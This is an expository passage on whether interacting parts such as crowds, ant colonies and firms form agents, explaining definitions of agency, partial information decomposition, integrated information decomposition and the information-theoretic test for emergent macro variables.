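# Can information decomposition and hierarchical emergence show when interacting parts form an agent?

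## What would it mean for a collection of parts to be an agent?

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in keeping with some goal or norm. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists use the word for people, animals, bacteria and some machines. In everyday speech, people also talk about groups as if they were agents, as when they say that a company wants a smaller office. Philosophers, biologists and economists have long asked whether a group is ever an agent in its own right, distinct from its members. Researchers have approached this question with tools from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and prediction, which let them compare what they can predict from a description of the whole with what they can predict from descriptions of the parts.

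A crowd, an ant colony and a firm show why the question is hard.

In *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025) studied the crowd in a 50-by-20-metre square during the San Fermín festival in Pamplona, Spain. The crowd numbered about 5,000, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper. An hour before the festivities began, there were two people per square metre. The density then rose to six, with a maximum of nine. At that maximum, hundreds of people swayed together once every 18 seconds without any push from outside. The researchers found the same oscillation in footage of the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg, Germany, where 21 people died.

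An ant colony's response to heat looks more like a choice. In *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, Gal and Kronauer (2022) put clonal raider ants in an arena with a heated floor. At 26 °C the ants settle into a nest around their larvae. When the researchers raised the temperature for 15 minutes, the ants grew restless and then, if the floor was hot enough, left the nest in a column. For colonies of 36 workers the threshold was about 34.1 °C. In a further experiment with colonies of 10 to 200 ants, larger colonies left at higher temperatures. Two familiar accounts of group sensing don't predict this. Pooling noisy estimates of the heat should make a larger colony more accurate without changing its threshold, while having more lookouts should make it react sooner. Gal and Kronauer therefore interpret the evacuation as a decision that takes into account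 both the temperature and the colony's own size. In their mathematical model, it results from local excitation and global inhibition among the ants.

One tradition in economics treats the firm as a legal fiction, a set of contracts that balances the conflicting aims of individuals. On that view, only the shareholders, managers and staff want things, not the firm itself. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the contrary view in *Group Agency* (2011). The dispute continues in Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026), which opposes their view with an account of how individuals align their intentions, based on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello.

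A collection of parts may be one agent, whether or not the parts are agents too. Or the parts may be agents while the whole is not, as in a crowd crush, where everyone is trying to breathe but the crowd itself is not trying to do anything. There may also be no agent at any level, as in a heap of sand.

### What definitions of agency share

*Defining Agency*, a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, gives a standard definition of an agent. It begins by collecting earlier ones. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Pattie Maes defined an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment. Barandiaran and colleagues object that such definitions rely on words like "perceive", "act" and "goal",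 which need explaining as much as "agent" does. They instead propose three conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

To meet the individuality condition, a system must mark itself off from its environment. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A cell, by contrast, keeps rebuilding the membrane that encloses it. Barandiaran and colleagues draw the boundary by counting a process as part of the system if it depends on at least one other process in the network, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest.

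Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity and does not merely undergo what happens to it. Barandiaran and colleagues write the idea as three equations, given here in slightly simplified notation:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during some interval T, where p is one of the conditions in Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how the two affect each other. The equations for S and E have the same form, so neither side controls the other. The only asymmetry is in the last line, where the agent's state changes one of the conditions in Q. For example, a diver standing on a cliff exchanges forces with solid ground. The diver then changes the conditions with a few muscle movements, causing a fall that gravity drives and the diver does not steer.

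Normativity is the condition that the activity can succeed or fail by a standard that belongs to the system itself. A planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity, whereas a bacterium can fail to find food, and it falls apart if it goes on failing. Barandiaran and colleagues try the conditions on five cases:

| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the activity? | Meets a norm of its own? | Agent? |
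|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Agency as Internal Control*, by Babcock and McShea, distinguishes having a goal from being an agent. A thing is goal-directed if it returns to its path after a disturbance and finds that path from many starting points. By this standard, even a rock falling down a well has a minimal goal, which Barandiaran and colleagues would deny because the rock cannot fail. Babcock and McShea don't count the rock as an agent either, because what guides it lies outside it. They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach, one dragged out by a rip current and the other escaping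 the noise of some children. Both trajectories have a direction, but only the swimmer who wants quiet is acting.

Together, these accounts give four working conditions for agency: a boundary between system and environment, activity that arises from within, sensing and acting across the boundary, and a goal or norm that the system can meet or miss. On these accounts, agency is a fact about the system's organisation. On a rival approach, the intentional stance, it depends on whether attributing beliefs and goals to the system is a good way to predict its behaviour.

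The Pamplona crowd does poorly on the four conditions. Its sway arises from within, but the square holds the crowd together much as a container holds a gas, and no way of swaying would count as a failure for the crowd. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) groups crowd dynamics with traffic jams and flocking birds, as patterns that follow in a law-like way from the parts and the surrounding conditions. He groups human organisations with living organisms, because their parts play specialised roles that keep the whole going. He adds that the line between the two groups is not sharp, and that a large thunderstorm falls near it.

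The colony is harder to classify. It senses heat and acts on it. A norm might also be involved, since Gal and Kronauer raise the possibility that a higher threshold is adaptive if moving is relatively harder on a large colony. Their experiment could not test for a boundary, because the researchers chose the members of each colony and kept them in the arena with a heated metal frame. Whether the firm is an agent depends largely on whether an agent has to be alive. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk points out that the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues do not mention life, and argues that an approach of this kind, unlike one based on intention, can show that a system that merely contains humans is an autonomous agent.

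### Interaction, a higher level, and an agent

Much confusion in this area comes from conflating three increasingly strong claims: that the parts interact, that a higher level exists above them, and that this higher level is an agent. Evidence for a weaker claim is not by itself evidence for a stronger one.

Gal and Kronauer's ant experiment is an example of evidence for interaction. They heated three colonies 24 times to 33 °C, a temperature at which a colony sometimes leaves and sometimes stays, and recorded whether each ant left. The average correlation between pairs of ants was 0.424. When they shuffled each ant's record across the 24 trials, which preserves how often she left but destroys any link with her nestmates, the correlation was far lower. Data shuffled in this way are called surrogate data. Because the temperature was the same every time, it cannot explain the result. A slow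 change in all the ants over the course of the trials might explain part of it, so the comparison supports interaction but does not quite prove it. It also does not settle whether there is a colony-level entity or whether that entity is an agent.

The claim that a higher level exists is part of the debate over emergence. The term goes back to the nineteenth-century writer George Henry Lewes, who used it for effects that are not simply the sum of their causes. As Barandiaran recounts, philosophers now require an emergent level to depend on its parts and to have regularities that one cannot directly infer from them. On "weak" versions, deriving the higher level from the parts takes a detailed simulation of them. "Strong" versions add that the whole has its own causal powers over the parts, which is much more contentious.

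### Coarse-graining and supervenience

We need a candidate for a higher level before we can ask whether it exists. A system's parts, or micro level, are the components whose states together make up its full state. A coarse-graining is a rule that maps these detailed states to fewer, broader ones. The result is a macro variable, which can serve as the candidate.

Gal and Kronauer used such a rule when they defined the "collective state" of a colony as the fraction of its ants outside the nest. If we record only whether each of 36 ants is inside or outside, there are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible micro states, but the fraction outside has only 37 possible values. About 9 billion of the micro states have exactly half the colony outside. The researchers then coarsened further to a yes-or-no measure of whether at least 90% of the colony stayed outside for 30 seconds.

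Every macro variable of this kind supervenes on the parts, meaning it cannot change unless something about the parts changes. For example, the fraction of ants outside cannot rise unless some ant leaves. But the parts can change without changing the macro variable, as when two ants swap places and the fraction stays the same.

Supervenience can be less direct than this. Suppose that a firm's three directors will open a new plant only if demand is high and costs are low. Anna believes both. Ben believes that demand is high but costs are not low, and Carla believes that costs are low but demand is not high. In a direct vote on the plant, two of the three would vote no. If the board instead votes on demand and costs separately, each condition passes two to one, and the board opens the plant. Now suppose Carla agrees with Ben on both points. The directors still split one to two on the plant,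 but the board now finds that costs are not low and does not build. The board's decision still supervenes on the directors, because it depends only on their full sets of judgments, but it is not a function of their views on the plant.

Philosophers who defend group agency emphasise such cases, which show how a group can have a view that most of its members reject without anything mysterious going on. But supervenience alone doesn't make something a level of organisation. The number of ants outside with a red tag supervenes on the ants just as the total does, and nobody would call it one. We need a further test to pick out the coarse-grainings that matter, and the usual test is prediction.

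### Measuring prediction in bits

Imagine a coin lying on a table. Once a minute, a machine turns it over with a probability of 1 in 10. Over a long run, the coin shows heads and tails equally often.

Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about a variable, given the probabilities of its values:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For someone who has not seen the coin, heads and tails are equally likely, and the formula gives 1 bit. Whether the machine will turn the coin in the next minute is much less uncertain, because it usually doesn't. If the probability of a turn is 0.1, the entropy is 0.469 bits.

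Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Let X be the face the coin shows now and Y the face it shows a minute from now. Before we look at the coin, our uncertainty about Y is 1 bit. Once we see X, we are uncertain only about whether the machine will turn the coin, and that uncertainty is 0.469 bits. The mutual information between the coin's present and its future is therefore 1 − 0.469, or 0.531 bits.

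Conditional mutual information measures what one variable adds for an observer who already knows another:

I(W; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, W)

Let W be the face the coin showed a minute ago. On its own, W carries 0.320 bits about Y. But once the current face X is known, W adds nothing, because the machine does not depend on history, so I(W; Y | X) is zero. Closure is based on the same kind of zero, where the fine detail of the parts adds nothing once the higher level is known.

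Conditioning can also increase the information a source provides. Let M record whether the machine turns the coin in the coming minute. By itself, M carries no information about Y, since a turn is as likely to produce heads as tails. For someone who can see the coin, M provides 0.469 bits about Y, and X and M together determine Y. Information available only from several sources together is called synergy.

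The same calculations apply to an ant colony. Let X be the full state of the ants and V the fraction of them outside the nest. With enough recordings, we can estimate how many bits of information V carries about its own value a minute later. Because V is a function of X, it can never carry more information about the future than X does. So when researchers claim that a whole predicts more than its parts, they must mean the parts taken separately.

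High mutual information between present and future is not necessarily a sign of agency. If the machine breaks down and the coin is never touched again, its present face predicts its future face perfectly, and the mutual information rises to one bit. The measure also doesn't depend on what the states mean. Swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" doesn't change it, and neither, by itself, does a norm that makes one outcome better than another for the system. Barandiaran and colleagues raise a related worry about using statistics to identify the active side of an interaction. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls follow nearly the same path except for a split second at the edge, so statistical measures would struggle to tell them apart without a large sample of nearly identical events. Experiments can sometimes provide such samples, as the repeated heating of the ants does, but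 observing a single crowd on one afternoon usually can't.

Information decomposition and hierarchical emergence both address whether a higher level exists. Information decomposition divides the information a system's present carries about its future among the parts and the whole, to test whether a macro variable predicts that future in a way that the parts, taken separately, do not. To study hierarchical emergence, researchers define a macro variable by coarse-graining the system, then test whether the variable's own past predicts its future as well as the full history of the parts would. If it does, the higher level follows its own rules.

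## How can information be divided between the parts and the whole?

Suppose we watch two ants to predict whether their colony will leave its nest. Mutual information measures how many bits the two ants together carry about whether the colony will leave, but not how those bits are divided between them. Some bits may be redundant, meaning we could get them by watching either ant. Some may be unique to one ant. The rest are synergistic, available only by watching both. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) proposed partial information decomposition (PID) to measure all three.

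PID starts from several sources (here the ants) and one target (the departure). With two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y, the amounts must satisfy three equations:

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

The quantities on the left are ordinary mutual information, which we can estimate from data. The four amounts on the right are unknown, and three equations cannot fix four unknowns. Subtracting the first two equations from the third does fix one thing, the difference between synergy and redundancy:

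Syn − Red = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y)

Researchers had long used this difference, the interaction information, to measure synergy, and they found it odd that it could be negative. Williams and Beer explained the negative values as cases where redundancy outweighs synergy. In one of their examples, the system has half a bit of each, so the difference is zero. To separate the two, we have to define one of the four amounts independently, and most researchers choose redundancy.

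### The minimum-information rule

Williams and Beer's definition works through the target's possible outcomes one at a time. An outcome y with probability p(y) has a surprise of log₂ 1/p(y), and seeing a source lowers that surprise on average by

I(Y = y; Xᵢ) = Σ p(x | y) [log₂ 1/p(y) − log₂ 1/p(y | x)]

where the sum runs over the values x of the source. For each outcome, the rule takes the source that provides less information, then averages over outcomes:

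Red = Σ p(y) minᵢ I(Y = y; Xᵢ)

Three small cases show how this works. In the first, the target is a fair bit (0 or 1 with equal probability) and both sources are copies of it. Each source carries 1 bit about the target, and the two together carry only 1 bit, so the whole bit is redundant.

In the second, the sources are independent fair bits and the target is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. One source alone gives no information about the target, but both together determine it, so the whole bit of information is synergistic.

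In the third, the sources are again independent fair bits, but the target is 1 only if both of them are 1 (AND). That happens a quarter of the time, so the target's entropy is 0.811 bits, and the two sources together provide all of it. If X₁ is 0, the target must be 0. If X₁ is 1, the target is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing X₁ therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so X₁ provides 0.311 bits, as does X₂. Each source provides 1 bit about the outcome 1 and 0.082 bits about the outcome 0. Because the two sources are equally informative about each outcome, the rule counts all 0.311 bits as redundant. Neither source has unique information, and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy.

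The sources can be redundant even though they are independent, because an observer who sees a 0 in either one learns the same thing, that the target is 0.

Some of these results hold under any rule that keeps all four amounts non-negative. For such rules, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that redundancy can be no larger than the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y), and no smaller than their sum minus I(X₁, X₂; Y). Both limits are 1 bit for the copy and zero for XOR, so any such rule must agree with Williams and Beer on those two cases. For AND, redundancy could lie anywhere between zero and 0.311 bits, and the minimum-information rule gives the maximum.

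### Two unrelated bits

The rule gives a questionable result when the target is the pair of sources. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits and let Y = (X₁, X₂). Each of the four outcomes has a surprise of 2 bits, and seeing either source alone lowers it to 1 bit. Since each source provides 1 bit about every outcome, the rule assigns 1 bit to redundancy. The pair carries 2 bits in total, so the rule must also assign 1 bit to synergy.

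| Case | Both sources together | Each source alone | Redundancy the equations allow | Minimum-information rule: redundant / unique / synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| AND | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 to 0.311 | 0.311 / 0 / 0.5 |
| Pair of independent bits | 2 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 / 0 / 1 |

All the amounts are in bits, and the range in the fourth column assumes that none of them is negative.

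*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) reviews the debate that followed. Harder and colleagues objected that the two sources provide the same amount of information but different content, because X₁ carries information only about the first half of the pair and X₂ only about the second.

This objection matters for the study of wholes and parts because researchers estimate a system's emergence capacity from the synergy between the present of its parts and their joint future. Suppose two coins lie in different towns and nobody ever touches them. If their present faces are the sources and the pair of future faces is the target, this is the case of the two independent bits again. The minimum-information rule therefore gives 1 bit of synergy between the present and the future of two unconnected coins. The equations fix the difference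 between synergy and redundancy, so every bit of redundancy that a rule adds by mistake also adds a bit of synergy.

Harder and colleagues proposed an identity axiom: if the target is the pair of sources, their redundancy should equal their mutual information. A weaker version requires only that this redundancy be zero when the sources are independent. Of the 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues compare, 13 meet the weaker version. These 13 divide the 2 bits into 1 bit unique to X₁ and 1 bit unique to X₂, with no synergy. One of them, by Bertschinger and colleagues, defines unique information by comparing the rewards a decision-maker could expect from using each source. Another, by Ince, counts as redundancy only the changes in surprise that the sources have in common.

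The other six measures give some redundancy, and there is an argument for this. If the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 are renamed A, B, C and D, the target no longer visibly consists of two halves. When the outcome is A, seeing X₁ rules out C and D, and seeing X₂ rules out B and D. Both sources rule out D, so their information overlaps. Finn and Lizier defend non-zero redundancy on similar grounds.

The main question is whether it matters what the target is made of. If information depends only on probabilities, renaming the target's values should not change it, and the appeal to two halves is no longer convincing. But when we study how a system of parts changes over time, the division of its future state into parts is given in advance, not an arbitrary label, so the critics seem to have the better case there. Liardi and colleagues also suggest that researchers who think about such systems in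 terms of mechanisms could expect independent parts to show neither redundancy nor synergy.

Many applied studies nevertheless use a still simpler measure, Barrett's minimum mutual information, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). It always gives the largest redundancy, and therefore the largest synergy, that the equations allow without making any amount negative. In an example adapted from Williams and Beer, a target has three equally likely outcomes, 0, 1 and 2. X₁ is a light that is on only for outcome 2, and X₂ is a light that is on only for outcome 1. Each light carries 0.918 bits about the target, and together they carry 1.585. Barrett's measure counts all 0.918 bits as redundant, which leaves 0.667 bits of synergy and no unique information. Williams and Beer's rule gives 0.585 bits of redundancy, a third of a bit unique to each light, and a third of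 a bit of synergy.

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) describe Barrett's measure as the standard choice for Gaussian variables, which follow a bell curve. They caution that it may not be appropriate for other data, though it still gives an upper bound on redundancy.

### More than two sources

An ant colony has many more than two members, and the decomposition quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of sources grows. With more than two sources, some terms mix redundancy and synergy. Let X₂ and X₃ be independent fair bits, let X₁ be their XOR, and let the target be a copy of X₁. An observer can learn the target from X₁ alone or from X₂ and X₃ together, but not from either X₂ or X₃ alone. The target's one bit is therefore redundant between X₁ and the synergy of X₂ and X₃.

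Williams and Beer arrange all such terms in a lattice, a diagram that places a combination of sources higher up if the information that its members share includes everything shared by the combinations below it. Given a rule for redundancy, we can calculate the terms one by one, starting at the bottom of the lattice and subtracting at each step what we have already counted. But the number of terms grows much faster than the number of equations:

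| Sources | Equations | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 63 | 7,828,352 |

With eight sources, the full decomposition has more than 5 × 10²² terms. Riedl and Rosas consider it intractable for six or more sources, and they list four alternatives. Researchers can calculate only the terms they care about, use a decomposition with fewer terms, decompose small groups such as triplets and combine the results, or settle for a summary measure.

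The best-known summary is the O-information, which measures the net balance between redundancy and synergy in a whole set of variables. Researchers can calculate it directly from entropies without choosing a definition of redundancy, so it avoids the dispute over the pair of bits. But as with interaction information, a value near zero may mean that the system has little redundancy and little synergy, or that it has a lot of both.

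### Properties that cannot all hold

After 2010, researchers tried to choose a redundancy measure by listing properties that any good one should have. Williams and Beer had required that the order of the sources not matter, that the redundancy of a single source equal its mutual information with the target, and that adding a source never increase redundancy. Others added that no term should be negative, that relabelling the outcomes should change nothing, and that the measure should obey the identity axiom. Although each property sounds reasonable, no measure can satisfy all of them.

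In *Reconsidering unique information* (2014), Rauh and colleagues proved that no decomposition can satisfy both Williams and Beer's three requirements and the identity axiom without allowing negative terms. In their counterexample, the sources X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits, the source X₃ is their XOR, and the target is all three together. Any two sources are independent and determine the third, so the target is equivalent to any pair, and the identity axiom implies that every pair has zero redundancy. But each source carries 1 bit about the target, for a total of 3 bits, and the target has only 2 bits of entropy. If no term is negative, the sources must overlap, so at least one pair must be redundant.

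Matthias and colleagues showed that this proof needs the identity axiom only for independent sources and does not need the requirement about adding a source. They also pointed out that Rauh and colleagues had relied on relabelling without listing it as an assumption.

Giving up the identity axiom, which was controversial anyway, would not remove every conflict. Matthias and colleagues found one that doesn't involve the axiom and arises with only two sources. Ordinary mutual information obeys a chain rule: the information about a target with two components equals the information about the first component plus the information about the second once the first is known. Matthias and colleagues show that redundancy cannot obey this rule if no term is negative and relabelling changes nothing.

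To see why, let the sources X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, let Z be their XOR, and let the target consist of X₁ and Z. If we take X₁ first, the sources have no redundancy about it, because X₂ carries no information about X₁. Once we know X₁, seeing it again adds nothing about Z, so there is no redundancy there either, and the total is zero. If we take Z first, the redundancy is again zero, because neither source alone carries information about Z. But once we know Z, each source determines the other, so both provide the full bit about X₁. The total is now 1 bit, although only the order of the target's components has changed.

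Any two of these three properties are compatible, so the designer of a measure can choose which one to give up. Liardi and colleagues checked all 19 measures against a list of such properties. Only three have no negative terms with three or more sources, and all three assign redundancy to the pair of independent bits.

In *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025) draw a more radical conclusion from the three-source example, which is that the terms need not add up to the total. For three variables, they propose a different scheme that leaves one synergistic term out of the sum. For four or more, they construct two systems with identical terms but different totals, and conclude that no way of summing terms on this kind of lattice will work. However, Liardi and colleagues found that a very similar argument in another paper by Lyu and co-authors depends on an unstated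 assumption that no term is negative. If negative terms are allowed, the three-source example does add up, because the sources have no redundancy and the synergistic terms sum to −1 bit, which reduces the 3 bits to 2.

Some researchers who use PID anyway accept negative terms and interpret them as misinformation, since seeing a source can make an observer less confident of what turns out to be true. Chicharro argues for giving up relabelling instead, so that the decomposition can depend on the make-up of the target. Riedl and Rosas reply that many of the measures agree in practice and that none is best for every purpose, so researchers should choose one that suits their data and question. Liardi and colleagues similarly advise anyone who wants to interpret the terms as amounts of information that could be sent down a channel to require that none is negative. For noisy recordings, they recommend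 a measure that changes little when the probabilities change little.

These replies are reasonable. The impossibility results rule out a perfect measure, but a measure can still be useful. With two sources, giving up the chain rule removes every conflict that Liardi and colleagues know of. But researchers should still check in each study whether the measures agree, particularly when claiming that a system has any synergy at all. For the two untouched coins, the answer can be 1 bit or none, depending on the measure.

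### From one target to a system over time

PID also allows only one target, which limits its use for studying wholes. We can treat the joint future of two ants as that target, but the decomposition then shows only where the information comes from, not which ant it ends up in. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) extends PID to several targets. The extended method, ΦID, divides the information that a system's present carries about its future by both where it comes from and where it ends up.

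For two parts, the information in the present may be redundant, unique to part 1, unique to part 2, or synergistic. The same four possibilities apply to the future, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 terms. The term Un₁→Red, for instance, is information that only part 1 carries now and that both parts will carry a moment later. Mediano and colleagues sort the terms into six groups:

| Present ↓ / Future → | Redundant | Unique to part 1 | Unique to part 2 | Synergistic |
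|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Storage | Erasure | Erasure | Upward causation |
| Unique to part 1 | Copy | Storage | Transfer | Upward causation |
| Unique to part 2 | Copy | Transfer | Storage | Upward causation |
| Synergistic | Downward causation | Downward causation | Downward causation | Storage |

Storage is information that stays where it is, and transfer is information that moves from one part to the other. The terms called "upward causation" and "downward causation" measure how well one set of states predicts another. Prediction from recorded data does not by itself establish a cause, so the mathematics does not fully justify these names.

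ΦID has the same main difficulty as PID. There are 15 equations for the 16 terms, so we must also define the redundancy term Red→Red, the information that both parts carry now and both will carry later. Mediano and colleagues mostly use an extension of Barrett's measure. They calculate how much information each part's present carries about each part's future, and take the smallest of the four amounts.

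Three tiny systems show what the method adds. Each has two coins on a table and a machine that acts on them once a minute.

- In the transfer system, the machine sets the second coin to the face that the first coin shows, then tosses the first coin afresh.
- In the XOR system, the machine sets the first coin to heads if the two coins differ and to tails if they match, then tosses the second coin afresh.
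- In the parity system, the machine either turns over both coins or leaves both alone, with equal probability.

In the transfer system, the only non-zero term is Un₁→Un₂, since information passes from one coin to the other. In the XOR system it is Syn→Un₁, because information that was available only from both coins together becomes available from one of them. In the parity system it is Syn→Syn. Each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails in the next minute, whatever either coin shows now, but whether the two coins match never changes. The pair therefore carries 1 bit of information about its own future.

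This persistent synergy is a clear, small example of a macro variable that predicts its own future when the parts taken separately predict nothing. Here the macro variable is whether the coins match. Like high mutual information, persistent synergy is not by itself a sign of agency.

### What older measures mix together

Before ΦID, researchers often tried to capture how far a system acts as a whole in a single number, Φ or "integrated information". Such measures are best known from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. One version takes the information that the whole system carries about its future and subtracts what each part carries about its own:

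Φ = I(X; X′) − I(X₁; X₁′) − I(X₂; X₂′)

Here X is the state of both parts now, and a prime marks the state a moment later. This measure equals 1 bit for all three coin systems, so it cannot distinguish transfer between the parts from synergy that persists in the whole.

The 16 terms show why. The information of the whole includes every term once. The information that part 1 carries about its own future consists of Red→Red, Red→Un₁, Un₁→Red and Un₁→Un₁, and the information for part 2 has the same form. Subtracting both parts from the whole leaves the two transfer terms and all seven terms that involve synergy, minus Red→Red, which the formula has subtracted twice. This double subtraction also explains the long-standing puzzle of why this version of Φ can be negative, since Red→Red outweighs everything else in a highly redundant system. Mediano and colleagues suggest adding Red→Red back once,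 and they call the corrected measure Φ_R.

They tested the correction on a simulation of the human brain that uses a map of its real anatomical connections. As they strengthened the coupling between regions, activity rose sharply at the point where earlier work had found that the model best fits recordings of awake people. Around that point, the old Φ, averaged over all pairs of regions, dropped well below zero, while Φ_R peaked. Someone relying on the old measure would have concluded that the brain is least integrated just where the model best resembles a waking one. But Φ_R still adds transfer to synergy, so a high value does not show which is present.

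Mediano and colleagues examined three other measures of integration in the same way and found that each captures a different mixture of terms. This helps explain why such measures often give conflicting results.

The same problem affects transfer entropy, a common measure of how much one part influences another. It is the information that part 1 carries about the future of part 2 for an observer who already knows the present of part 2. In ΦID it breaks down into four terms:

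I(X₁; X₂′ | X₂) = Un₁→Un₂ + Un₁→Red + Syn→Un₂ + Syn→Red

Only Un₁→Un₂ is transfer in the strict sense. Mediano and colleagues applied the breakdown to recordings of heartbeat and breathing from 40 healthy people watching the film *Fantasia*. Transfer entropy was higher from breath to heart than from heart to breath, as earlier studies had found, but the strict transfer term did not differ significantly between the two directions. Most of the difference in transfer entropy came from synergy between heart and breath that later appeared in the heart alone.

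Because all these results depend on a definition of redundancy, Mediano and colleagues repeated them with a second definition, an extension of Ince's measure, and reached the same conclusions. Across 1,053 data sets from biology, physics, social science and simulations, the values of Φ_R under the two definitions had a rank correlation of 0.95. This is good evidence that the definitions rank systems in nearly the same order from less to more integrated, but weaker evidence about whether a particular system has any synergy. Two measures can produce the same ranking even if only one of them gives that system a value of zero.

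Most of these analyses also consider only two parts at a time. The theory covers larger systems, but three parts already give 18 × 18 = 324 terms. Looking only at pairs can miss a whole entirely. Suppose there are three coins on the table, and the machine either turns over none of them or turns over one of the three possible pairs, with all four moves equally likely. Whether the number of heads is odd or even never changes, so the three coins together carry 1 bit about their future. But the present faces of any two coins carry no information about the future faces of those two, and all 16 terms for that pair are zero.

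## When does the whole predict more than its parts?

In the system of three coins, nobody can predict the next face of any single coin, but the parity of the number of heads (odd or even) never changes. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) built a theory around cases like this, in which a macro variable is emergent if it predicts the system's future in a way that the parts, taken separately, do not. They call this "causal emergence", but other researchers use that name for a different measure, so "emergence by decomposition" is clearer.

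To state the condition exactly, let X be the present state of the whole system, X₁ to Xₙ the parts, and V the macro variable. As before, a prime marks the state a moment later. V is emergent if

Un(V; X′ | X₁, …, Xₙ) > 0

We treat V as another source alongside the parts and ask what information it provides about the future that no single part does. The parity of the three coins provides 1 bit about the next state, because it rules out four of the eight possible arrangements. No coin alone provides any information about the next state, so the full bit is unique to the parity.

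All the parts together determine V, so the test has to compare V's predictions with those of each part alone. The theory concerns prediction, not explanation. Rosas and colleagues say that it has nothing to do with strong emergence as the philosopher David Chalmers defines it. Their simplest examples don't fit the usual definition of weak emergence either, because we can see why the parity persists without running a simulation.

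We can make the test stricter by comparing V with groups of parts. V is emergent of order k if it has information that no group of k or fewer parts has. The parity of the three coins is emergent of order 2, because knowing any two of the coins gives no information about it. No variable can be emergent of order n in a system of n parts, since all n parts together determine it. Most applications so far have used order 1, according to *Greater than the parts*, a review of the theory by Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022). The rest of this section also uses order 1 unless stated otherwise.

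The theory also requires V to supervene on the parts, which means that V must be calculated from their present state, possibly with some random noise. An average over the past hour would generally not qualify. A variable that depends on something the researchers did not record would not qualify either, but it is a practical danger because it could still pass the practical test below. For example, the daily temperature in Paris predicts itself fairly well, and the states of three coins in London don't help predict it, so the temperature would pass the test even though it is not a property of the coins.

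### Emergence capacity

Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has at least one emergent macro variable if and only if its parts have synergy about their joint future, that is, Syn(X; X′) > 0. We can therefore test whether a system has any emergent macro variable without first choosing a candidate.

The proof uses the whole state X as the macro variable. The unique information in X is the information that no single part provides. This is the synergy, which is available only from several parts together. Any other macro variable is a function of X, perhaps with noise added, so it cannot have more unique information than X. The synergy is therefore an upper limit on how emergent any macro variable of the system can be. Rosas and colleagues call it the system's emergence capacity.

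The macro variable in the theorem's proof is a complete description of the parts, which few people would call a higher level. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge this and say that researchers will usually want a variable that is shorter to describe than the full state. A positive capacity shows that emergent variables exist, but it doesn't identify a useful one. Calculating the capacity also requires a redundancy rule, and researchers disagree about which to use. It also takes far more data as the number of parts grows.

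### Two kinds of emergence

An emergent variable of the whole can predict a single part, which is called downward causation. For example, in the two-coin XOR system, whether the coins differ now determines what the first coin will show next.

In causal decoupling, the whole predicts itself, or some other collective property, in a way that no part does now or later. The parity of the three coins is an example of *pure* decoupling, because it predicts nothing about any single coin. Rosas and colleagues describe such a variable as a "statistical ghost" that persists without any individual part influencing it or being influenced by it. Taken literally, this is an overstatement, since turning over one coin by hand would change the parity at once.

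The two kinds can occur together. Rosas and colleagues construct a system whose parity both persists and determines the next state of one part. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) separates the two contributions by dividing the synergy in the present according to where it ends up:

emergence capacity = downward causation + causal decoupling

For two parts, causal decoupling is the term Syn→Syn, and downward causation is the sum of Syn→Red, Syn→Un₁ and Syn→Un₂.

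### The practical criterion

Because the full decomposition is so hard to calculate, Rosas and colleagues offer three simpler quantities for testing a chosen V. They use only ordinary mutual information:

Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ; V′)

Δ = maxⱼ [I(V; Xⱼ′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ′)]

Γ = maxⱼ I(V; Xⱼ′)

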